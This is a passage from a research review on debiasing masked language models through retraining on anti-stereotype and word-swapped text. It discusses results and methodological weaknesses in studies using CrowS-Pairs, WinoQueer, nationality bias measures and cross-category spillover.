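| ΔP, before | 0.915 | 0.881 | −0.034 |
| ΔP, after | below 0.001 | 0.295 | about 0.295 |
| CRR, before | 0.388 | 0.314 | −0.074 |
| CRR, after | below 0.001 | 0.093 | about 0.093 |

The original model predicted the "white" version slightly better, and the retrained one predicted the "black" version better. The preference rose on both measures, so the pair counts toward BSRT.

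After retraining, DistilBERT ranked every word of the "black" version first. In the "white" version, the nine words have a total CRR of 9 × 0.093, or 0.84. Any word not ranked first adds at least 0.5, so only one word can have ranked lower, and it must have ranked sixth (1 − 1/6 = 0.83). That word is almost certainly "white". The model had learned to predict "black" in this sentence, which it had probably read 30 times, and that alone was enough to change the pair's score.

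### Results by category

The table gives the BSRT on ΔP after training on the anti-stereotype half. Lower numbers mean that more pairs moved away from the stereotype.

| Category | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3.81 | 12.38 | 11.43 | 12.38 |
| Physical appearance | 6.35 | 7.94 | 12.70 | 19.05 |
| Sexual orientation | 7.14 | 13.10 | 7.14 | 14.29 |
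| Disability | 10.00 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 5.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 12.21 | 11.63 | 13.95 | 11.63 |
| Nationality | 13.21 | 16.35 | 14.47 | 16.35 |
| Race | 13.95 | 11.05 | 13.76 | 12.40 |
| Age | 14.94 | 12.64 | 17.24 | 14.94 |
| Gender | 19.85 | 28.63 | 19.47 | 25.95 |

Retraining moved every category in the intended direction in every model. In BERT, 101 of the 105 religion pairs moved away from the stereotype, as did 210 of the 262 gender pairs. In all 36 cases, McNemar's test showed a significant change in which sentence the models preferred.

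Training on the stereotyped half had the opposite effect, with BSRT between 71 and 91 in every category and model. The two halves have the same number of sentences, and each sentence differs from its counterpart by only a few words, so extra training can't explain the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the content of the retraining text matters.

Measured bias changed least for gender in all four models, although most researchers have found gender the easiest category to debias. In BERT, the difference between the changes for gender and age is within sampling error, but the difference between gender and religion far exceeds it. The agreement between models is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because each distilled model inherits much from its larger original. *FineDeb* (2023), which describes a different debiasing method for BERT, also reports near-perfect StereoSet scores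 for race and religion but not for gender.

Zalkikar and Chandra don't explain the gender result, but one conjecture is that it comes from how people wrote the pairs. The anti-stereotype sentence usually names the advantaged group, as in the example about the rich, but in some pairs it names the disadvantaged group, as in "She addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company". Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, scored these two kinds of gender pair separately, and their averages imply that about two in five gender pairs are of the second kind. In the rest of the benchmark, fewer than one in ten pairs are.

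A model that learned only to assign a higher probability to "Christian" would therefore shift most religion pairs in the intended direction. A model that learned to assign a higher probability to "he" would shift some gender pairs away from the stereotype and others toward it. If this is right, part of the large shift in the other categories comes from a general preference for words like "Christian", "white" and "rich" rather than from a reduction in bias.

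About 1,200 sentences may also be too few to shift words as common as "he" and "she", whose associations BERT learned from billions of words. Either explanation would fit the results of retraining on the stereotyped half, where gender again moved least in three models and second least in DistilBERT. Those results count against the idea that gender had less bias to remove, since that training should have added bias.

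### Results on other measures

Zalkikar and Chandra also calculated BSRT with three older measures. One is the original CrowS-Pairs formula, and the others come from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, who proposed hiding nothing. Their All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) gives the model the complete sentence S and asks it to reproduce every word:

AUL(S) = Σ log P(w | S) ÷ number of words, summed over every w in S

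The task is nontrivial because the network must recover the words from its compressed representation of the sentence. BERT predicts 82.8% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs correctly this way, compared with 63.0% with one token masked at a time. A variant called AULA weights each word by attention.

Kaneko and Bollegala objected to hiding words when measuring bias. They argued that a word's probability is a poor guide to bias if the model can't predict the word. They also argued that hiding words favours advantaged groups, because their names are more common in BERT's training text. For example, "Americans" appears 116,064 times in their copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books, and "immigrants" 53,054 times. Zalkikar and Chandra reply that these models are trained to fill in hidden words, so a measure of retraining should include any bias that shows up when they do.

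The table gives BERT's results on these measures and on CRR after training on the anti-stereotype half. A dagger marks a significant change in the model's sentence preferences.

| Category | CRR | CrowS-Pairs formula | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 16.19† | 23.81† | 31.43† | 35.24† |
| Physical appearance | 17.46† | 22.22† | 63.49 | 61.90 |
| Sexual orientation | 14.29† | 22.62† | 48.81 | 47.62 |
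| Disability | 20.00† | 20.00† | 53.33 | 51.67 |
| Socioeconomic status | 12.79† | 30.23† | 52.33 | 55.23 |
| Nationality | 22.01† | 25.79† | 39.62† | 39.62† |
| Race | 16.47† | 31.78† | 46.12† | 47.48† |
| Age | 20.69† | 32.18† | 44.83† | 49.43† |
| Gender | 29.39† | 33.21† | 50.00 | 53.44 |

On CRR and the CrowS-Pairs formula, all nine categories still moved in the intended direction, and gender still moved least. The effect and the differences between categories were smaller with the CrowS-Pairs formula, which never hides the group words. That would be expected if part of the movement on ΔP came from the group words themselves.

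AUL and AULA show no significant change in five categories, including gender. Their results for RoBERTa are much closer to those of the other measures. RoBERTa scored below 50 on both in all nine categories, with gender at 33.59 on AUL and 40.08 on AULA, and only physical appearance showed no significant change.

Retraining may only have made both sentences in every pair easier to reproduce, shrinking each gap without changing its direction, which could explain BERT's odd results on AUL. Pairs in which BERT originally favoured the stereotype would then count as moving away from it, and the rest would count as moving toward it. Before retraining, BERT favoured the stereotype on AUL in 66.7% of religion pairs and 30.2% of physical appearance pairs, so shrinking gaps would give a BSRT of 33.3 for religion and 69.8 for physical appearance. The actual figures are 31.4 and 63.5. In all nine categories,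 the actual figure is between 1 and 9 points below the predicted one. For the stereotyped half, it is between 3 and 12 points above.

On this reading, retraining on the anti-stereotype sentences moved BERT slightly in the intended direction on AUL. Most of the change came from smaller gaps, which would be welcome if it held for other sentences too.

Zalkikar and Chandra prefer their own measures because these detect the effect of retraining more accurately. They expected BSRT to fall below 50 in every category after training on anti-stereotypes and to rise above 50 after training on stereotypes, which gives 72 predictions across four models, nine categories and two kinds of training. Results from ΔP, ΔPA and CRR matched all 72 predictions, and those from CRRA matched 99%, compared with 94% for the CrowS-Pairs formula, 93% for AUL and 88% for AULA.

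This test is based on the assumption that retraining changes bias in every category, so a perfect score can't also be evidence that it does. The test also favors ΔP, because masked-word training reduces −log P(true word), and ΔP is that quantity minus the corresponding figure for the best guess. Training on a sentence therefore lowers its ΔP almost by definition, but doesn't directly lower the ΔP of its counterpart in the other half.

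### Training and testing on the same sentences

The main weakness of these results is that the models were trained on most of the sentences later used to test them. Nangia and colleagues offered CrowS-Pairs as a benchmark for measuring progress toward less biased models, but it can't do that for a model trained on its sentences.

The researchers held back about 300 sentences, but their scores combine these with the rest. If retraining had no effect on the held-back pairs, about half of them would move toward the stereotype by chance. That would produce a BSRT of about 10 even if the model had learned every training sentence perfectly. BERT's scores for religion, physical appearance and sexual orientation are below 10, which hints that some of the effect carried over to unseen pairs, though a general preference for words like "Christian" could also have lowered these scores. Its gender score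 of 19.85 gives no sign that the effect carried over. Separate scores for the held-back sentences would show whether it did.

Like the stereotype score, BSRT counts direction but not size, so it doesn't show whether a model stopped near parity or went past it. BERT almost certainly moved away from parity in at least one category, nationality. By ΔP, the original model favoured the stereotype in only 47.2% of nationality pairs, so it already leaned slightly the other way, and retraining moved 87% of the nationality pairs further in that direction. The same is true of age in DistilBERT, which started at 47.1%. A low BSRT can therefore mean that a model has acquired the reverse bias.

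Zalkikar and Chandra didn't report whether the retrained models could still handle ordinary text. Training for 30 passes through about 1,200 short sentences, many of them insulting, could plausibly have made the models worse at it.

### Anti-stereotype training with separate tests

A better experiment would retrain an encoder on anti-stereotype sentences in all nine categories and test it on sentences from a different source. Nobody seems to have published one, but a few narrower studies used different material for training and testing.

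In the closest study, *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues wanted to find which of BERT's weights hold gender stereotypes. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing one gendered word and one word with a stereotyped association, such as "childcare" or "programming". By swapping only the gendered word where necessary, they made an anti-stereotype version of this text, in which it never matched the stereotype, and a stereotyped version, in which it always did. They then continued BERT's masked-word training on each version, with four random seeds.

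| Test | Trained on stereotypes | Trained on anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, art and science (0 is parity) | 0.93 | −0.75 |
| StereoSet, gender (50 is parity) | 61.03 | 58.86 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50 is parity) | 57.92 | 52.77 |

The WEAT test measures how closely BERT links men and women with words for art and science, many of which were on the researchers' training lists. Anti-stereotype training reversed BERT's stereotype on this test, and the reversed stereotype was nearly as strong as the one produced by training on stereotyped text. On the two broader tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the retrained BERT still favoured the stereotype, but it scored about 1.4 and 4.5 points better, respectively, than the untreated BERT in the survey by Meade and colleagues.

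Lutz and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the tests, since StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs include many associations that the training text did not cover. Their experiment is a reason to read Zalkikar and Chandra's results cautiously, because a model can learn the reverse of the stereotypes in its training sentences and still keep most of the others.

Thakur and colleagues used far less text. They picked sentences on which BERT was especially biased and replaced gendered words with phrases such as "he or she". The edited sentences treat men and women equally rather than reversing a stereotype, but they serve the same purpose. After training on 100 such sentences from StereoSet, BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs averaged 53.1 over three runs, down from 57.25. Training on only ten sentences brought it to 54.5. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points in both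 cases, so a single run could easily have shown almost no gain or twice the average gain. BERT's language modelling score on StereoSet fell from 84.2 to about 81 in both cases.

One of their cruder variants, which replaced every gendered word with "person", produced the best CrowS-Pairs score of all, 50.6, with little loss of language ability. But BERT scored the sentence about men higher in most gender pairs, whichever group the stereotype was about. It scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 61.5% of pairs where that sentence was about men, and in 43.6% of pairs where it was about the disadvantaged group (mostly women), so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

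Only Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, report separate results for several categories. They trained GPT-2, a decoder, on both halves of CrowS-Pairs and on sentences from WinoBias, which pair occupations equally often with men's and women's pronouns. They froze most of the model's weights to protect its language ability, tried training different parts of the network, and tested the results on StereoSet. The table gives stereotype scores averaged over ten runs, where 50 is parity.

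| Weights trained | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 62.67 | 63.97 | 60.35 | 58.02 |
| Normalisation layers (0.03%) | 60.07 | 61.30 | 61.73 | 58.57 |
| The same, plus word positions (0.66%) | 60.34 | 61.17 | 61.38 | 57.91 |
| The same, plus word vectors (32%) | 64.71 | 61.12 | 60.04 | 56.05 |
| The same, plus new input and output layers (32%) | 66.08 | 60.69 | 60.10 | 54.85 |
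| All weights | 61.47 | 62.46 | 60.87 | 57.27 |

No setting improved all four categories. With few trainable weights, the scores for gender and profession improved and the score for race got slightly worse. Training the word vectors as well made the gender score worse than the original model's, while the religion score improved by two or three points. Gira and colleagues suggest that gender and profession did well in their best models because about a third of the training sentences came from WinoBias, which covers only those two categories. The largest gain in any category was 3.3 points, in a model trained on thousands of sentences written to expose or balance stereotypes.

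## Sexual orientation, nationality and age: groups that word swapping rarely covers

Zalkikar and Chandra retrained encoders on sentences about nine categories but tested them mostly on the same sentences. Evidence from separate tests is scarce for sexual orientation, nationality, age and disability, largely because word swapping, the standard method, is hard to apply to these categories.

### Why swapping suits gender

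English has few gendered words, and most come in pairs. The most frequent are pronouns, which appear in almost any passage about a person, so a list of several dozen pairs covers a large share of a corpus. Text indicates other characteristics less often, which is largely why gender accounts for 70% of the rewrites that Qian and colleagues collected for PANDA.

Qian and colleagues note that some earlier swapping programs left out race words such as "black" and "white" because they are ambiguous. Age is often expressed in numbers. In one PANDA passage, the narrator is about to turn eleven and claims to "rival most boys my age". To make the narrator a young adult, an annotator changed "eleven" to "eighteen" but left "boys" alone, while the perturber changed "eleven" to "twenty" and "boys" to "men". A program that uses a word list would have to include numbers and distinguish ages from prices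 and dates.

Nationality words don't come in pairs, so a list of 30 countries allows 435 two-way swaps. Most of these make the sentence false; "the president of Mexico flew home to Oaxaca" makes little sense if France replaces Mexico. BERT's vocabulary also makes swapping harder. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found that BERT has a single token for 134 of the 193 United Nations members and splits the other 59 names into pieces. Names of poorer and less frequently mentioned countries tend to have more pieces ("Eswatini" has at least four). During masked-word training, the number of hidden pieces reveals part of the answer, so "France" and "Eswatini" are never interchangeable to the model.

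Sexual orientation is harder still to swap, because writers seldom state it for the majority. "He came out as gay" has no natural counterpart with "straight", and "straight" usually means something else. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, used Google Translate on a set of English test sentences. It rendered "straight" as "gerade", the German for a straight direction, in roughly 10,000 places, and "queer" as "seltsam", meaning strange, in roughly 8,000. A text can also reveal orientation without any such word, as "his husband" does. Swapping one partner's gender would change the couple's orientation, but a program would first have to work out which people are partners.

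### Automatic word lists

Some of these obstacles come from the labour of writing lists. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, automated that part:

1. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". A program collects BERT's vectors for every occurrence of the two words in a corpus and trains a classifier to tell them apart.
2. The classifier picks out other words whose vectors fall clearly on one side, such as "uncle" or "countess".
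3. A second network re-expresses each vector so that the first few numbers carry gender and the rest carry everything else. The program replaces those first few numbers with the average for the other gender and converts the result back, which yields the word's counterpart.
4. The program swaps words using the new list, hides any word that looks implausible in its context, and has the text generator BART fill the gaps. BART then trains on the corrected pairs and learns to rewrite text by itself.

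The last step deals with mistakes like the one an earlier program made when it turned "Bachelor and Masters" into "Spinster and Mistresses". The automatic list is mostly sensible, but it pairs "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary".

Tokpo and Calders tested the method by training BERT classifiers on swapped examples, so their results concern task fine-tuning rather than retraining. In a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, the gap between men and women in correct positive predictions was 0.133 without swaps, 0.055 with an older hand-made list and 0.057 with the automatic one. For toxic comments, the gaps were 0.120, 0.010 and 0.040. The automatic list did about as well as the hand-made one for professions and somewhat worse for toxic comments.

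The experiments measured only gender bias, although the method is meant for any characteristic that a pair of words can define. In the only example for religion, the system started from "catholic" and "muslim" and rewrote a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism in 1579 so that he converted to Sunni Islam. Nationality would be a harder test because the method starts from two groups and ignores words that BERT splits into pieces, which would exclude nearly a third of country names.

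### WinoQueer: a test built from a survey

For sexual orientation, the main alternative to swapping words is retraining on real text by or about the group. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a large scale in *WinoQueer* and built their own test for it, which also covers gender identity.

Felkner and colleagues recruited 295 LGBTQ+ adults online and asked which stereotypes had harmed them, whereas CrowS-Pairs took its stereotypes from crowdworkers in the general public. They extracted 182 predicates from the answers, such as "are faking their identity", and combined them with 11 sentence templates, 60 first names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity groups. A program then paired each sentence with a copy about the majority, so "Most people who are queer are groomers" was paired with the same claim about people who are straight. This produced 45,540 pairs, compared with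 84 on sexual orientation in CrowS-Pairs.

The number of pairs slightly overstates the amount of evidence, because each predicate appears in about 250 pairs on average. A stereotype score of 67 would have a standard error of 0.2 points if all the pairs were independent, and 3.5 points if pairs with the same predicate always gave the same result. The true figure is presumably somewhere between. Felkner and colleagues also acknowledge that most survey participants were American and that the sample under-represents older people and Black, Hispanic and Native American people.

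They scored each pair with the original CrowS-Pairs formula. All 20 models they tested favoured the stereotype overall, with scores from 55.8 to 79.8.

### Retraining on news and tweets

Felkner and colleagues collected two sets of text from January 2015 to September 2022. One has 118,894 articles on LGBTQ+ issues from US news media, and the other has 4.3 million tweets. They trained two copies of each of 16 models, one on the news and one on the tweets, for a single pass. Nine of the models are encoders. ("Uncased" models ignore capital letters.)

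| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 74.49 | 45.71 | 41.05 |
| BERT-base, cased | 64.40 | 61.67 | 57.81 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 64.14 | 53.10 | 43.19 |
| BERT-large, cased | 70.69 | 58.52 | 56.94 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.18 | 64.33 | 54.34 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.09 | 57.19 | 58.45 |
| ALBERT-base | 65.39 | 54.70 | 43.86 |
| ALBERT-large | 68.41 | 61.26 | 55.69 |
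| ALBERT-xxlarge | 55.93 | 54.95 | 50.70 |
| Mean score | 67.1 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Mean distance from 50 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Every encoder's score fell with both kinds of text, and the average after retraining on the tweets is close to 50, which is parity. That average overstates the improvement, because three models fell well below 50 and offset others that stayed above it. BERT-base uncased went from 74.49 to 41.05, so it now attaches the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people more often than to LGBTQ+ people. The mean distance from 50, which avoids this cancelling, still fell substantially, from 17.1 to 6.2.

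How much better tweets worked than news also depends on which of the two measures is used. Felkner and colleagues conclude that tweets are generally more effective, and the mean score after tweets is 5.5 points lower than after news. In distance from parity, the advantage shrinks to 1.6 points, with five of the nine encoders ending closer to 50 after tweets and four after news. Tweets moved the scores further, but often past 50.

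It isn't clear how bad an overshoot is. Felkner and colleagues say nobody has yet defined what a score below 50 means here. Some of the stereotypes are offensive whoever they describe, while others matter less when applied to straight people. The researchers suggest that less training text or better-chosen settings would bring the scores closer to 50.

The paper's headline figures for all 16 models are mean drops of 10.28 points for news and 17.98 for tweets, but its before-and-after columns give 9.27 and 16.97. The error comes from one decoder, OPT-350m. Its score fell by 12.49 and 12.20 points, but the paper lists the drops as 28.76 and 28.47.

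### Why the scores fell

Felkner and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on ordinary news or tweets, so some of the improvement could come from extra training alone. Damage to the models can't explain all of it, though, because a model that was guessing would score about 50, and three of these models moved well past that.

WinoQueer's stereotype score may also mislead because nearly every sentence in the test is hostile. A model trained on millions of tweets in which words like "queer" appear beside hashtags and the names of bills may assign a slightly lower probability to any plain sentence about queer people, whether insulting or kind. That alone would lower its stereotype score. Adding some flattering sentences to the test would show whether this happened.

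The results also can't settle whether text *by* a community works better than text *about* it, which is Felkner and colleagues' explanation for the tweets' advantage. They found the tweets through hashtags used by opponents of anti-transgender legislation, such as #transrightsarehumanrights, and hashtags for events, such as #lesbianvisibilityday. Many of the writers were surely LGBTQ+, but nobody checked. Tweets by campaigners also differ from news reports in length, style and attitude, any of which could explain the advantage.

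### Uneven gains among LGBTQ+ groups

A single score for all LGBTQ+ people hides large differences between groups. Before retraining, cased BERT-base scored 64.40 overall, but its scores ranged from 27.33 for stereotypes about pansexual people to 91.72 for those about transgender people. For four of the nine groups, it already favoured the version of the sentence about the majority.

Retraining helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general, and much less with those about nonbinary and asexual people. Retraining on the news articles raised the average bias score for asexual people, which was already the highest of any group. These comparisons average all 16 models, including decoders, and individual models varied widely.

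The choice of text is a likely explanation, since the search terms for the news articles included "gay", "lesbian", "trans" and "bisexual", but not "nonbinary" or "asexual". Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the text by group and balancing it. The smaller groups also have little effect on the overall score. By Morch and Braun's tally, the umbrella terms "LGBTQ" and "queer" account for 44% of the pairs and nonbinary people for 4%, so the score gives the most weight to the umbrella terms, and retraining worked best for one of them.

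### The pilot study and its test of gender bias

In an earlier pilot, *Towards WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022) retrained BERT and SpanBERT, a variant that learns by filling in longer gaps, on smaller versions of the two corpora. They used a simpler test that compares sentences about straight and gay couples, such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him".

| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
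|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.77 | 57.32 | 55.33 |
| BERT-large | 76.33 | 70.30 | 71.76 |
| SpanBERT-base | 46.00 | 50.61 | 49.64 |
| SpanBERT-large | 48.37 | 56.28 | 44.04 |

BERT-base improved a lot and BERT-large only a little. SpanBERT-large started near parity, and retraining on either kind of text moved it away from parity, in opposite directions. Retraining can evidently increase bias in a model that shows little of it, at least by this test.

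The pilot also went beyond intrinsic scores. Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared accuracy (F1) on feminine and masculine pronouns:

gender ratio = F1 on "she" and "her" ÷ F1 on "he" and "him"

A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. The researchers had expected retraining on queer text to narrow the gap between men and women. The four models' ratios ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 without retraining. Of the eight retrained models, one had an unchanged ratio and the other seven had ratios 0.01 or 0.02 lower. These drops are small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

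Retraining did little harm to accuracy on a standard version of the task. The largest drop was 1.8 points of F1, for BERT-base retrained on the tweets, and most of the other changes were under a point.

### German, Dutch and larger models

Morch and Braun repeated the experiment in German in 2026. They translated all of WinoQueer and corrected 64% of the translations. They also surveyed 103 queer German speakers and turned the answers into 387 new sentence pairs. Nonbinary identities account for 26% of the identity mentions in the new set, compared with 4% of the pairs in WinoQueer.

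They proposed a second score that reflects the size of each preference as well as its direction. If s₁ is the sum of log probabilities for the stereotyped sentence and s₂ the sum for the other, then

soft score = 100 × s₂ ÷ (s₁ + s₂)

The invented sums for the "fat" and "thin" sentences above, −10.74 and −11.40, give a soft score of 51.5. This is a slight preference, but the ordinary stereotype score would count it in full. A drawback of the soft score is that the same gap between two sentences counts for less when the sentences are longer, because their sums are larger in magnitude.

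*WinoQueer-NL* (2026) adapts the test to Dutch and measures bias in both encoders and next-word models. It retrains the models on 2,208 posts from queer-friendly servers on the social network Mastodon and recent articles on queer topics from *taz*, a left-wing newspaper. This text totals only 4.9 million words, and each model was trained on it for three passes. Bias fell on average across eight models, four of them encoders, but not consistently for every model or identity. This agrees with the English results on the main point and suggests that uneven gains aren't peculiar to one corpus.

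Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, used the English news corpus to fine-tune three much larger decoders. They trained added weights equal to about 0.04% of each model's total and scored the models on an expanded WinoQueer. They could recover only 54% of the news articles and none of the tweets, because Twitter had closed its academic access programme in 2023. Other researchers can therefore no longer check the tweet corpus, which was the more effective of the two.

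| Model | Gender identity | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.83 → 58.83 | 70.45 → 43.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.78 → 44.11 | 79.39 → 44.43 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.86 → 21.07 | 65.20 → 33.83 |

All six scores fell, and Menke and Hagendorff report a significant reduction in bias, but Gemma ended further from parity than it started in both columns. The result could also depend on the exact word within a single model. Mistral's score fell from 96.89 to 16.59 for "gay", but only from 99.13 to 85.07 for "asexual". For "ace", a short form of "asexual", it fell from 78.34 to 32.77. Overshooting therefore also occurs outside encoders and tweets.

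### Nationality

National bias can have practical consequences. A BERT classifier trained to detect toxicity flagged 12.9% of harmless comments that mentioned Afghanistan, but only 1.7% of those that mentioned Italy. Ahn and Oh (2021) give these figures in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* as background to the most informative retraining experiment on nationality. They treat ethnic and national bias together because finer ethnic groups seldom appear in the training text.

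Their measure uses sentences such as "A person from ___ is an enemy", with 30 countries and 70 descriptions of people, most of them occupations or legal statuses. Some countries are likelier than others in any sentence, so they divide each country's probability by its probability when the description is hidden as well:

P′(country) = P(country | description visible) ÷ P(country | description hidden)

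The Categorical Bias score is the variance of log P′ across the countries, averaged over all sentences and descriptions. It is zero when a description raises or lowers every country's probability by the same factor. In an invented example with three countries, the description "enemy" leaves America's probability unchanged, quadruples Iraq's and halves France's. The values of log P′ are 0, 1.39 and −0.69, and their variance is 0.75.

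Ahn and Oh studied separate BERT models for eight languages. The biases varied with history. America was the most likely "enemy" in the English and German models, and Japan was the most likely in the Korean one. They retrained the models on ordinary text after swapping country names so that each country appeared about equally often. They also trained each model on ordinary text without swaps, a control that most studies of encoders lack.

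| Language | Original BERT | Extra training, no swaps | Extra training with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.807 | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| German | 5.846 | 5.604 | 4.831 |
| Spanish | 12.370 | 10.604 | 2.271 |
| Korean | 15.293 | 6.995 | 7.458 |
| Turkish | 8.326 | 3.742 | 3.847 |
| Chinese | 65.412 | 44.423 | 40.955 |
| Arabic | 3.678 | 1.415 | 1.335 |
| Greek | 16.126 | 6.730 | 7.278 |

Swapping lowered the score in all eight languages compared with the original models, but in only four compared with plain extra training. The reduction relative to extra training was large only in Spanish, at 79%. It was 14% in German, 8% in Chinese and 6% in Arabic, and in the other four languages swapping did slightly worse. In English, the extra training accounts for the whole improvement.

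These figures are strong evidence that before-and-after comparisons can mislead, but weaker evidence that swapping nationalities doesn't work. Ahn and Oh describe freezing BERT's main network during this training, which would leave only its output layer to adjust, so training more of the network on swapped text might have reduced bias more. They also give only one figure for each condition, without a margin of error. Nobody seems to have tested why swapping worked so well for Spanish.

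The paper's preferred remedies don't alter the text. A multilingual BERT with extra training had the lowest bias scores in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. In the other four languages, aligning the model's vectors with those of the English BERT, which was the least biased to start with, worked best. The paper warns that even a successful method can replace one disfavoured country with another.

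Later work adds little on nationality. Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, retrained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on swapped English Wikipedia and tested it in five languages. Their test includes nationality, but the swaps they describe cover only gender, race and religion, and they report only the reduction for all categories combined. Measured bias fell by 12.7% in English and by between 3.9% and 6.3% in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. Dropout without swaps reduced it by 9.6% in English and did slightly better than swapping in Thai and Indonesian.

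Zhou and colleagues tried to improve BERT's performance on rarely mentioned countries, a different problem from stereotyping. BERT fills in the name of a frequently mentioned country correctly 42% of the time and a rarely mentioned one 26% of the time. For the poorest country in the world, it predicts China, India or Brazil. They trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Its performance improved by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the rest. The 20 countries' share of its guesses more than doubled from 17%. The retraining seems to have overcorrected, since 20 of the 134 countries in the original test would be about 15% of the right answers.

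### Age and disability

Evidence on age is very thin. It consists mainly of FairBERTa's mixed results and Zalkikar and Chandra's nine-category comparison, and there appears to be no study devoted to retraining an encoder against age bias. *AGR* (2024), which concerns large language models, describes research on reducing age bias as limited. It attributes part of the difficulty to age being continuous and changing over a person's life, which complicates any method based on swapping one group for another. *AGR* rewards the model during training for treating age groups alike, so it provides no evidence about masked-word training on altered text.

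The nine-category comparison seems to provide the only retraining result for disability bias in encoders. Other studies have measured this bias. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) had BERT fill gaps in sentences that mention various disabilities. It used a program that rates sentiment to score BERT's ten most likely words for each gap, and found more negative words when the sentence mentioned a disability. *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* (2021) examines how disability bias in BERT combines with gender and racial bias. *AccessEval* (2025) covers large language models and recommends adding text about disability to the training data, but does not test this.

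Word swapping would face the same obstacle with disability as with sexual orientation, because writers rarely mention that someone can see or walk. Felkner and colleagues' approach avoids this obstacle, and they hope other communities will adopt their survey method. No one seems to have retrained an encoder on text by disabled or older people and then tested it on stereotypes those people reported.

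## Whether reducing one bias changes the others

Most of the experiments so far retrain a model to reduce bias in one category and test it on the same category. But an encoder has a single set of weights, so training aimed at gender may also change how the model treats religion or age. Researchers call this side effect spillover, and there are reasons to expect that it could either reduce or increase the other biases.

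Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, suggest why reducing one bias might reduce others. The words "women" and "Black" both appear in writing about discrimination, so a model may give them similar vectors. Training that weakens the link between "women" and hostile words could then also weaken the link between "Black" and those words. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, instead expect harm to other categories. Western texts often discuss religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and occupations, so forcing a change in how a model represents gender may disturb how it represents religion. Both arguments assume that representations of different categories overlap, so overlap alone can't show whether reducing one bias will help or harm the others.

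### The missing experiment

A proper test would debias a model for one category, measure bias in all the others, and compare the results with a control model given the same amount of training on unaltered text. Without that control, a change like the 7.6-point fall in BERT's religion score that Meade and colleagues obtained using dropout without word swaps could be mistaken for an effect of debiasing another category.

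Nobody seems to have tested whether reducing one bias changes the others in an encoder retrained on altered text. Meade and colleagues retrained three BERTs but published each one's bias scores only for the category it was meant to debias. Qian and colleagues debiased for several categories at once, as did Zalkikar and Chandra. Felkner and colleagues' pilot retrained on queer text and found no improvement on men's and women's pronouns, but it covered no third category.

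### The nearest evidence from encoders

Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, came closest. They changed the weights of BERT and RoBERTa using only 240 pairs of sentences about gender and occupations, such as "The professor could not attend the talk because he was preparing for the keynote" and the same sentence with "she". For each pair, a program hides the pronoun and calculates two gradients, which are the weight changes that would make "he" or "she" more likely. It divides the model's weights into about 100,000 small groups and compares the two gradients within each:

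similarity = cos(gradient for "he", gradient for "she")

Weights with high similarity probably handle grammar and other features the two sentences share, while those with low similarity probably handle gender. The program adjusts only the groups of weights with the lowest similarity, making the stereotypical pronoun less likely. Ordinary retraining instead makes the words of a text more likely.

The team then scored the models on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, with all categories pooled.

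| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 → 53.4 | 87.3 → 83.7 | 55.1 → 54.8 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 → 57.0 | 91.7 → 83.9 | 59.3 → 58.4 |

Only about 12% of StereoSet's public missing-word items concern gender. If only those items had changed, BERT's gender score would have had to fall by about 29 points, and RoBERTa's by about 45, to produce the overall improvement. The effect almost certainly extended to items about other subjects, but some of it came from lost language ability. By the earlier guessing calculation, that loss could explain about a fifth of BERT's improvement and two fifths of RoBERTa's.

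Yu and colleagues conclude that training on gender and occupations "can also partially mitigate bias across other domains". The pooled scores are consistent with that, but they would look the same if the gain extended no further than StereoSet's items on professions. On CrowS-Pairs, which has no separate category for professions, the gains are about 5 pairs for BERT and 14 for RoBERTa, out of 1,508.

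### RobustDebias and training in phases

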